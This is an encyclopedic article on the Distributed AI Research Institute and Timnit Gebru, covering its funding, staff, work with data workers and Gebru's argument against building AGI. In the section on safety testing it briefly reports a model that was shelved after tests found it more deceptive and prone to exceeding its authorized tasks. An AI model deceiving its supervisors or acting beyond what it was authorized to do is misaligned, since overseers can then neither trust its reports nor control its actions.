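# The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Timnit Gebru's critique of artificial general intelligence

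## How DAIR was founded, who pays for it and who works there

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a small nonprofit in Oakland, California. It studies the harms of artificial intelligence and tries to do AI research with the people the technology affects. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a research paper. She has since become one of the best-known opponents of building artificial general intelligence.

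Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed AI system that could do most or all intellectual tasks rather than one defined job. The field has no agreed definition of AGI, and Gebru bases part of her critique on this. A large language model is an AI system that learns to produce language by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text across very large amounts of writing, with a small correction after each error. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and some researchers think AGI would pose one.

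### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the exit from Google

In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was already known for a 2018 study she co-wrote that found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software. That autumn she and Mitchell worked on a paper about language models with the linguist Emily M. Bender of the University of Washington, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major and several others at Google. Its title was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Google used language models in its search engine and machine translation. Gebru later told the Associated Press, in *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), that she and her co-authors saw a rush toward ever larger models and wanted to warn people against it.

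Part of the warning was about carbon emissions and the price of computing. The paper cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best network design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. In 2021 Google engineers led by David Patterson, who knew what hardware the search had used, corrected the estimate, putting the emissions about 88 times lower. The paper's point about fairness doesn't depend on that figure. People in the Maldives or Sudan bear the effects of climate change early, while the models of the time mostly served English speakers. The paper also warned that rising computing prices would shut out researchers without a rich employer.

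The paper's argument about bias starts from who writes the web. OpenAI had trained its GPT-2 model on pages linked from the forum Reddit, and surveys showed that Reddit's American users were mostly young men. The paper argued that more text from the same places would add few missing points of view, and that a model trained on it would repeat the prejudices it contains. Gebru has kept to this argument. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview broadcast that August, she described the internet as a store of "hegemonic views" and Wikipedia as overwhelmingly Western and male.

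The paper's title comes from its claim about meaning. According to the paper, a language model combines words based on how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, so they readily take fluent text for the work of something that understands. Researchers have disputed this claim more than any other in the paper.

In November 2020 Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and what the objections were, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Around the same time she sent a sharp message about the company's record on diversity to an internal mailing list. A manager replied that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper came in too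 late for the normal review and left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. On 2 December Gebru wrote on Twitter that Google had "immediately fired" her, as Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* reports.

Google and Gebru mostly agree on the order of events. Gebru offered to leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them and ended her employment sooner than she had proposed. Google calls that a resignation and Gebru calls it a firing, but Google clearly chose the date. Even accounts friendly to her differ on the reason. Democracy Now! attributes the firing to the paper, while DAIR's staff page attributes it to her complaints about discrimination at work. Gebru told the Associated Press only that "part of what happened" had to do with the paper. The quarrel over the paper and the message about diversity fell within days of each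 other, so it may be impossible to separate them as causes.

More than 1,200 colleagues protested, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's profile *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity*. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later. The paper came out in March 2021 and listed Mitchell as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru doubts that the paper would have attracted much attention if Google had kept her.

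### The launch and the legal form

Gebru announced DAIR exactly one year after the tweet. In its press release, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), DAIR said it aimed to push back against "Big Tech's pervasive influence" over how AI is researched, built and used. It also called itself "community-rooted", its term for research in which the people concerned help to shape the questions, the methods and the uses of the results. "Distributed" meant that researchers would stay where they lived instead of moving to Silicon Valley. The institute's first research fellow, for example, had grown up in a South African township and was studying the traces of apartheid in satellite images. Gebru also wanted to be free to conclude that some systems should not exist, which she thought was hard to do inside a company that sells them.

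At first DAIR was not a separate legal entity. It was a sponsored project of the nonprofit Code for Science & Society (CS&S), as *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* explains. In such an arrangement, an established charity receives the grants and handles the administration, so the new group can start work without first setting up its own charity. Several early grants to DAIR therefore appear in foundations' records under CS&S's name.

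DAIR is now an independent charity with 501(c)(3) tax-exempt status. According to its tax filing, republished on the website Siviq, its first tax year began on 8 March 2024. It had no activity under its own name until that July. The filing lists three voting board members: Gebru, the internet scholar Safiya Noble as chair, and the Kenyan data scientist Ciira wa Maina as secretary and treasurer. Noble and Maina had advised the project from the beginning. Gebru may appoint up to four directors at her discretion, and the board cannot change that rule without her written consent.

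### The money

DAIR started with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew. The press release named the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as funders. Tech Brew also counted the Rockefeller Foundation, whose *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) puts its contribution at nearly $200,000.

The Ford Foundation has been DAIR's steadiest supporter, with three grants totaling $3.35 million in five years. The foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records $1 million approved in October 2021, two months before the launch. A second grant of the same name, approved in August 2023, added $1.1 million. The third, which went directly to DAIR, is listed as *General Support* and provides $1.25 million, approved in April 2025 for a period ending in September 2026.

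The MacArthur Foundation made two awards to DAIR through Code for Science & Society between 2021 and 2023. It then gave DAIR a 22-month grant of $800,000 in 2025, according to MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation also supports the institute. In 2026, DAIR received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a fund supported by ten foundations, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ford, MacArthur and the Kapor Foundation are among the ten, so much of this newer money comes from DAIR's earlier funders.

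DAIR took in $7,130,636 and spent $1,704,218 in the year to June 2025, its first active year as a separate charity. Neither figure is a good guide to a normal year.

The income probably includes a one-off transfer, most likely from Code for Science & Society, of money it had been holding for DAIR, though the public filing withholds donors' names. DAIR counted about $4.5 million of its income as "public support". Tax law limits how much of a gift from a private donor, including foundations like Ford and MacArthur, a charity may count this way, but the limit does not apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities. Under that limit, a handful of foundations could have supplied only a small part of the $4.5 million.

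The reported spending of $1.7 million probably understates what DAIR spends in a full year. The filing lists $198,191 in officer pay but only $3,749 for Gebru, the only paid officer. The form reports a person's pay by calendar year and an organization's costs by fiscal year, so DAIR's own payroll seems to have begun in the last days of 2024. The $1.7 million would then include about six months of salaries. DAIR had $5.4 million in net assets at the end of the fiscal year, which would cover roughly three years of spending at the reported rate, and a good deal less if a full year of salaries costs twice as much.

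### How independent is it?

Gebru herself raised the problem of depending on donors when DAIR began. In an opinion piece for The Guardian, which Tech Brew quotes, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy" and the government's agenda for AI research. If she antagonized a funder, she would risk her colleagues' jobs as well as her own. DAIR planned to earn a growing share of its income from consulting on AI ethics so that it would depend less on gifts.

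There is little sign that this happened. Contributions made up 99.7% of DAIR's income in the year to June 2025. It earned $2,396 from its programs and about seven times as much from its investments. One year is weak evidence, and this year was unusual, but consulting income would have to grow several hundredfold to cover even half of the year's costs.

DAIR depends on foundations about as heavily as a research nonprofit can. The press release claimed independence from the technology industry, and DAIR's record on that is fairly good, since no technology company appears among the funders that it or the foundations have named. Some of the money has roots in the industry. Mitch Kapor made his fortune with the software company Lotus, and Humanity AI's partners include Omidyar Network and the Packard Foundation, whose wealth goes back to eBay and Hewlett-Packard. These fortunes are older than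 the present AI companies, and Gebru's harsh public criticism of those companies has not stopped the grants. DAIR's independence from the foundations themselves is harder to judge, because it is unclear what DAIR would do if its research displeased a funder such as Ford.

The terms of the grants help protect DAIR's independence. Ford's latest award and MacArthur's are for general support, which DAIR can spend on whatever it thinks important, and donors had placed no restrictions on about $4.5 million of its net assets. A foundation that disliked a particular study could not easily take that money back, but it could decline to renew its grant, and grants last only about two years. Gebru's power to appoint directors protects the institute from a takeover by donors but also makes it unusually dependent on her.

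Her own preferred remedy has a similar weakness. In the Guardian piece she called for dedicated government funding of independent AI research, just after complaining that technology leaders steer the government's agenda. In *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she said that the incentives of American science should no longer come from corporations or the military and that "the funding needs to come from a different place", but she did not say where. She praised Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organization that builds language tools on a small budget and runs its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon, and said DAIR had tried to adopt some of its practices. Needing less money is perhaps the more realistic route to independence for an institute of DAIR's size.

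### Who works there

Gebru is executive director. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies campus protest movements and the data behind AI systems, is director of research. She and the engineer Dylan Baker came from Google's Ethical AI team in February 2022. Hanna published her farewell to Google that month, and the press reported both departures the same week. Wikipedia's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* incorrectly dates their move to February 2023.

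In November 2025, DAIR's staff page also listed Mike Medow as head of operations. Nyalleng Moorosi, a senior researcher, was one of the first employees of Google's research lab in Africa, and Kathleen Siminyu works on language technology for African languages. Many of the others are fellows, and several work part-time or have a main job elsewhere. Milagros Miceli leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany. Asmelash Teka Hadgu co-founded Lesan, a company that makes translation software for Amharic and Tigrinya.

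Some fellows have backgrounds outside research. Adrienne Williams began organizing in 2018 while teaching at a charter school, and did more of it in 2020 after working as an Amazon delivery driver. Krystal Kauffman does piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and leads an organization of its workers. Meron Estefanos is a radio journalist who has spent 17 years negotiating the release of kidnapped refugees. The page also lists Bender, co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among the outside academics.

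DAIR is geographically distributed, as its name suggests. According to the tax filing, it had 15 people outside the United States, including seven in sub-Saharan Africa and four in Europe, and work abroad accounted for more than a quarter of the year's spending.

### The award and the book

On 30 September 2026 Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize that the philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created in 1980 for work toward a more just and peaceful world. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) cites her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". The other recipients were a Pakistani human rights lawyer, a Georgian legal association and a network of women farmers in southern Africa. ABC News reported in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination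 and unchecked AI* (2026) that the jury chose among 200 nominations from 72 countries.

Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning*, is part memoir and part manifesto. It follows her from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which she fled as a girl, through Stanford, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Interviews about it began to appear in the summer of 2026. Simon & Schuster will publish it in the United States on 16 February 2027, and Hatchards lists the British edition for 2 March.

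## DAIR's research with communities and data workers

DAIR offers community-rooted research as an alternative to the usual academic study, in which a researcher chooses the research question, spends the grant, is named as the author and keeps the data, while the people being studied answer questions. DAIR's illustrated booklet *Towards truly community-centered research*, from August 2024, criticizes academics who "parachute" into a community, take its knowledge and collect the credit. DAIR wants people who have experienced a technology's harms firsthand to lead the research.

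The booklet consists of questions for researchers, such as whether community collaborators get the same money and recognition as the researchers and whether they can use the findings. DAIR sets no minimum standard that a project could fail, but an outsider can still check who chose the research question, who got paid and credited, and who controls the data and results. Consultation usually changes none of these. A company that asks residents about a finished system may fix some faults, but it has already decided what the system is for, and it still owns the data.

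### Mapping South Africa's townships

Raesetje Sefala, DAIR's first research fellow, grew up in a township in Limpopo province, a few miles from large houses where white families lived. As a child she kept asking her father why, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024). She turned the question into a master's thesis before DAIR existed and continued the work at the institute.

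Under a 1950 law, the apartheid government forced Black, Coloured and Indian South Africans out of the cities and into townships with small, uniform plots. The law has since been repealed, but the townships remain, and the census office puts them in the same category as wealthy suburbs, "formal residential". The government uses the census to divide up public money, so it can easily overlook what a township lacks.

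Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) set out to separate the two in *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*. They started with the 1,655 places that the census office had classed as formal residential. Ten graduate students, at least one from each of the nine provinces, went through the whole list and marked the places they believed to be townships, often after asking relatives or people who lived there. A place counted as a township if at least three students marked it, or if one did and Wikipedia also listed it as a township.

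The team then trained a model to recognize neighborhood types from satellite images. The first version classified 61% of pixels correctly, but farmland made up more than half of the training data, so a model could score well by labeling everything as farmland. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The census map showed the intended use of land rather than what was actually on it.

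To fix this, the team drew a circle around each of the 12.5 million buildings in a national record and gave the circle the land-use label of its surroundings. Kappa rose to 0.63, and to 0.76 when they merged twelve categories into four: wealthy neighborhoods, non-wealthy neighborhoods, nonresidential buildings, and land without buildings. The finished dataset has 6,768 images from 2006 to 2017, with labels for the 550 images from 2011.

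As a trial, the team applied the model to 2017 images of Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg. They estimated that about 90% of vacant land had stayed vacant since 2011. Of the land that developers had built on, about 60% had become wealthy neighborhoods and 30% non-wealthy ones.

These percentages are uncertain because the team had no labels for 2017 and so could not measure the model's errors. The model classed only about 45% of the area that was wealthy in 2011 as still wealthy in 2017. Neighborhoods rarely change that fast, so much of the apparent change is probably error. The direction of the result has better support, because a separate study of Gauteng also found that wealthy housing dominated new construction.

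In January 2024 DAIR shared the data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute that was advising the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Sefala also hoped to help Ndifuna Ukwazi, a Cape Town group that had mapped 2,700 parcels of unused or underused public land to show that the city had room for affordable housing.

By DAIR's own standard, the project did well in its choice of question and use of local knowledge, but less well in giving residents control of the data. Anyone can report a wrong label on a public map, but researchers, not township residents, decide who may download the dataset. The researchers have a good reason to restrict access, because insurers, lenders or armies could use such a map against the people who live in the areas it covers.

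### African languages and the Tigray war

About 7 million people speak Tigrinya as their first language, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages*, but little Tigrinya text is online. Wikipedia had 217 articles in Tigrinya when Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin described their system for translating between Tigrinya, Amharic and English in *Lesan* (2022). Human judges preferred it to Google's and Microsoft's systems in all six translation directions. Lesan pays people for carefully chosen text instead of scraping the web, according to the United Nations' *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*.

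Lesan's developers ran that comparison themselves in 2021, and it is weak evidence of who leads now. But at the time it was a good counterexample to the idea that a small company cannot compete with one giant system for every language. DAIR and Lesan partnered in 2022 to build free tools for analyzing social media in Tigrinya, Amharic and related languages.

The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, had shown why someone might want such tools. It lasted from 2020 to 2022 and killed about 600,000 people, according to *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026). Ali led a DAIR study, published in 2025, of what people need to know to recognize incitement in wartime posts. Seven activists, journalists and former moderators spent four months labeling 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million, using a rulebook based on the policies of X, formerly Twitter.

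At first the seven annotators disagreed on 71% of the posts, and after five meetings they still disagreed on 40%. One Amharic post read "Clean the cockroaches". An annotator who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout did not see the threat, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*. Another, who had been archiving hateful posts from abroad, knew that the Ethiopian government and its allies called Tigrayans cockroaches.

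The researchers also compared discussion with majority voting, which commercial moderators often use to settle disputes. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the two methods gave different labels in 51% of cases. This doesn't prove that discussion gives the right answer, since a persuasive person can sway the others. The more useful result is that the task was hard even for specialists who had plenty of time. Commercial moderators have much less time, and the 15 the team interviewed described working in dialects they did not know and having little say when they disagreed with a decision.

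X did not reply when the Resource Centre asked for a response. Meta faces a lawsuit in Kenya over similar failures on Facebook. One of the claimants is the son of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor whom militiamen murdered in 2021 after Facebook posts called for his death. Kenya's High Court has allowed the case to go ahead but has not yet decided whether Meta is liable.

### Who employs the people behind the data

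Content moderation is one kind of data work, the human labor of collecting, labeling and filtering the data and outputs of AI systems. Moderators' decisions also become training data for software that detects hate speech. Other data workers outline objects in photographs, check a model's answers, or pretend to be a chatbot when the software fails.

Data workers rarely work directly for the company that uses their labor. A developer may sign a contract with an outsourcing firm, which hires, trains and supervises the staff. It may also post tasks on a platform such as Mechanical Turk, where people around the world earn a few cents per task. In both cases, the developer sets the budget and another company deals with the workers.

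The journalist Billy Perrigo traced the payments through one such chain for TIME in *The $2 Per Hour Workers Who Made ChatGPT Safer* (2023). OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi, $12.50 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, less than a sixth of what OpenAI paid. Sama said the rate also had to cover buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

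### The argument of the Noema essay

A few months before the TIME article, Williams, Miceli and Gebru published *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), DAIR's best-known statement on the subject. They argued that AI ethics should prioritize helping workers organize across borders.

Their argument starts with ImageNet, a 2009 collection of images labeled by workers on Mechanical Turk. In 2012 a neural network trained on it beat every rival at recognizing objects, and companies began to buy labeled data in bulk. They found cheap labor among refugees, prisoners and others with few options. The essay cites pay as low as $1.46 an hour after tax, and Sama moderators who had 50 seconds to judge each video, regardless of its length. People who cannot afford to lose such a job cannot easily object to how the work is done or what it is for.

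The essay argues that if companies had to treat these workers properly, they could not spread harmful systems as quickly, because "their market calculations would simply dissuade them". It concludes that better labor conditions would do more for AI ethics than the usual efforts to remove bias from data.

The case for decent treatment doesn't need this last step, which is weak. The step holds only if data work is a large enough share of an AI system's cost for higher wages to change a company's plans, and the essay gives no figure for that share. Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing could probably pay their labelers several times as much without changing their plans.

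The essay also stretches its subject by giving a lot of space to Amazon's drivers. Software monitors these drivers, who, like Williams herself, sometimes buckled the seat belt behind their backs to save time. This is a serious complaint about management by algorithm but only loosely one about how AI gets made, although the essay does point out that Amazon could use data from drivers to train their replacements.

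The part about organizing has held up better. Williams and her co-authors noticed that well-paid engineers can protest with less risk than contractors, and that companies work hard to keep the two groups apart. Amazon fired two designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers speak about the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

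### The Data Workers' Inquiry

Milagros Miceli had spent years interviewing data workers in Argentina and Bulgaria. Her papers won awards, but the workers' conditions stayed the same. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she describes coming to feel that she had "built a career on those data workers' stories". In 2023 she began a project in which data workers would do the research themselves. DAIR runs it with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. The project is modeled on a questionnaire of 100 questions that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880.

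*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes how the project's organizers recruited 25 data workers from ten countries in Latin America, Africa, Europe and the Middle East. Each worker chose a question and interviewed or surveyed colleagues. The organizers paid each worker €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours, or €1,750 to €2,450 in total. They chose that rate because it is about what an entry-level researcher at a German university earns. Each worker also had an adviser, a budget for paying interviewees, and a lawyer's review before publication. The workers own what they made and are named as its authors unless they prefer to stay anonymous.

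The Inquiry goes further than the township study on all four of the earlier tests. The organizers still influenced the results by editing drafts and helping with the structure. Miceli writes that every suggested edit felt like "a small betrayal".

Several of the inquiries are about pay. Alexis Chávez reported that Mechanical Turk pays some workers in Amazon gift cards, which ties them to the platform, especially in countries with unstable economies. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, made an animated film about irregular hours and unpaid time on labeling platforms. Mophat Okinyi examined what happened in Kenya after the platform Remotasks shut thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024.

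Secrecy agreements were a subject of the research and also affected how it was done. Three people who moderated Facebook and Instagram for the outsourcing firm Telus Digital in Germany had signed strict agreements, but they still named Telus and Meta in their podcast. They used false names, distorted their voices, and spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. They also complained that their trade union had offered them no legal protection.

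Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan's report for the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024) draws on more than 15 participants and describes trauma and drug dependency among Meta's moderators in Nairobi. Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content at Sama, collected migrant women's accounts of sexual and physical abuse. Many of the women depended on their employer for a visa. The interviews distressed Ranta so much that the organizers brought in a trauma therapist, which Miceli now thinks they should have done sooner.

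Data Workers' Inquiry had 16 pieces by May 2025 and now lists 24. In June 2025 Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a former moderator who became a clinical psychologist, published a plan for mental health care for data workers. Other inquiries cover TikTok's moderators in London, Apple's contractors in Spain, and workers in Kenya who had intimate conversations with users who thought they were talking to a machine.

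### Mechanical Turk and Turkopticon

Krystal Kauffman, one of the Inquiry's organizers, worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk before she became a researcher. A client there can reject work and refuse to pay for it, and a worker with many rejections loses access to better tasks. Workers once could not see a client's record, so Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a website where workers review clients. The workers' organization that Kauffman leads grew out of the site. Reviews cannot force Amazon to change its rules, but they help workers avoid clients who reject work unfairly, and they do not depend on a researcher or a grant.

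### How common are the harms?

The Inquiry does not provide enough evidence to answer this. The organizers accepted only workers who were already involved in organizing, partly because they had the contacts to cope with retaliation. Such workers are also more likely than their colleagues to have grievances. The pay of €35 an hour, many times what a moderator in Nairobi earns, could tempt participants to tell sympathetic organizers what they hoped to hear, though at least one openly favored free-market policies and criticized socialism. The testimony is still good evidence that these things happen, and of how they happen.

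Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. Median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Janine Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work*, surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries for the International Labour Organization (ILO). Median earnings were $2.16 an hour including unpaid time, and nearly nine in ten workers had had work rejected or payment refused. Silberman co-authored that survey, but Hara's team measured pay directly and found almost the same median.

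So low pay was normal on these platforms, at least in the late 2010s. AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade model answers, often for tens of dollars an hour or more, and the old medians don't describe their pay.

The evidence on psychological harm is thinner and comes mostly from lawsuits. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. In Kenya the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and Sama, and diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress in about four in five. People who sue over trauma are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered it, so the share among all moderators is probably lower. But more than 100 people with severe symptoms is a lot for one contractor's operation, even if none of their colleagues were ill.

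Meta replied that its contracts require counseling, round-the-clock on-site support and private health care, and that its contractors pay above the local industry standard. Moderators have disputed how much of this they received. The pay comparison is also a weak defense because the complaint is about the industry as a whole.

### What changed for workers

The clearest result, though small, came after Ranta discovered that a group of dismissed moderators, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. The project and its partners raised money, and eleven of the women got new passports and went home.

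The Inquiry also contributed to some gains in organizing. Kenyan workers founded the Data Labelers Association, and the Inquiry helped them launch it in February 2025. Miceli also mentions a works council at Telus in Germany, but the moderators there had organized it before they joined the Inquiry. Several participants took their demands to the European Parliament. Miceli writes that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry".

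The biggest legal change came on 12 June 2026, when the ILO adopted its first convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, as Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reports. The convention sets standards on pay, safety and management by algorithm. It covers data work, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, and applies to self-employed people as well as employees. The Inquiry had published a report proposing ways to strengthen the draft. There is no sign that the report was decisive, since the convention also covers drivers and couriers, whose unions had pressed for rules for years.

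Workers will gain nothing from the convention until their governments ratify it and put it into national law. Even then, it will help some data workers more than others. Someone who labels images on Mechanical Turk clearly works through a digital platform, but a moderator with an ordinary employment contract at an outsourcing firm probably does not. Most of the worst accounts of trauma come from those firms.

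## The case against AGI as a goal and against talk of extinction

Gebru would object to AGI even if every data worker earned a good wage. Part of her objection is an engineering argument, which she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made in a 2024 paper called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper also traces the wish to build AGI to eugenics, but the engineering argument doesn't need that history. It goes roughly as follows:

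1. Engineers establish that a system is safe by testing it on a stated task under stated conditions.
2. AGI has no stated task and no stated conditions.
3. So nobody can properly test AGI for safety.
4. Researchers should therefore build systems with a defined scope instead.

The third step of the argument is that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Gebru and Torres also apply the argument to today's chatbots, which they call "unscoped and thus unsafe", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

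### A translator and a general assistant

Suppose a company sells a program that translates Amharic news into English. The company can draw 3,000 sentences at random from Amharic newspapers and have bilingual readers grade the translations. If they find no serious mistranslations, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistranslation is below about one in 1,000. That figure holds only for sentences like those in the sample, but the company can state on the label that the program is meant for news and not for prescriptions.

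Now suppose the company sells a general assistant. One customer asks it to translate a prescription, another asks it to write accounting software, and a twelve-year-old asks for advice about a friend. The company can't draw a random sample of all uses because there is no defined set of them. It can report how the assistant did on any set of questions, but it can't use that result to estimate the error rate for whatever customers ask next.

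The contrast is less clear in practice. People will paste asylum applications into the news translator even if it is labeled for news only. Users can also limit the scope of a general model. A hospital that uses one only to summarize discharge letters can test it on discharge letters. The argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended chatbot than against the model behind it.

Developers also respond by testing for dangers instead of uses. They check whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or deceive its supervisors. They sometimes act on the results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October 2026, because it fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that in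 OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

But failing such a test is much more informative than passing it. OpenAI learned something definite about GPT-6.1 Astra from its failure. A pass would have meant only that the tests didn't turn up any of the faults somebody had thought to look for. Computer processors are general-purpose too, but unlike language models, they have manuals that define what every instruction must do, so engineers know what counts as an error.

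Gebru and Torres state the third step too strongly, since tests for listed dangers do provide some evidence. A weaker version is still true: nobody can give the kind of assurance for a general assistant that the translator's maker can give for the translator. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI*, which takes large-scale risks seriously, criticizes companies for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, so that outsiders can't easily tell how much safer the systems have become.

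The last step of the argument leaves out what would be lost by giving up general models. Lesan's translator did once beat Google's, but general models now do things for which no scoped tool exists. In November 2026, three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, as Scott Aaronson relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

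Gebru would reply that the money went into one kind of system, so nobody knows what the others could have done. In 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper, she objected even to the phrase "slowing down AI", because it implies there is only one way to develop AI. She would like small organizations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. Her proposal is reasonable to try, though it doesn't show that small models would match the large ones.

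### A milder case against the goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that researchers who share the word "AGI" wrongly assume they share a goal. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the goal without an argument for it. Their case doesn't depend on whether safety tests work. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead at Google, is one of the paper's 16 authors.

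The paper also describes "generality debt", which researchers run up when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term is analogous to technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they take a shortcut. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including a wide range of tasks, many kinds of input, and success on tasks absent from the training data. A claim of progress toward generality is hard to refute if the person making it can switch between these meanings.

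They propose replacing the one vague goal with several specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. This proposal is easier to defend than Gebru and Torres's argument because it is less restrictive. A research field could follow it and still build large general models for some of its goals.

An earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), warns that skeptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. This matters for the second premise because definitions of AGI differ in whether they can be tested. Some are too vague to test, but a company could turn OpenAI's definition into a list of jobs and test a system on each.

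Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who does not oppose ambitious AI, also rejects the concept of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed idea even in its most coherent form. The paper favors specialization, but as its title suggests, it calls for superhuman and adaptable systems, which are very different from a translator for one pair of languages.

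### The pause letter and the reply

Gebru had doubts about talk of extinction well before ChatGPT. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. She recalls him answering that climate change would not kill every human and AI could. In a November 2022 Wired essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", she argued that donors who feared a hostile superintelligence had helped finance the race to build larger language models.

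In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the institute asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. Gebru's testability argument leads to much the same demand, and the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support.

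That paper's four listed authors objected to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and labor. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter served the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of that institute's main donors.

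Two months later, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Goudarzi (2023) reported.

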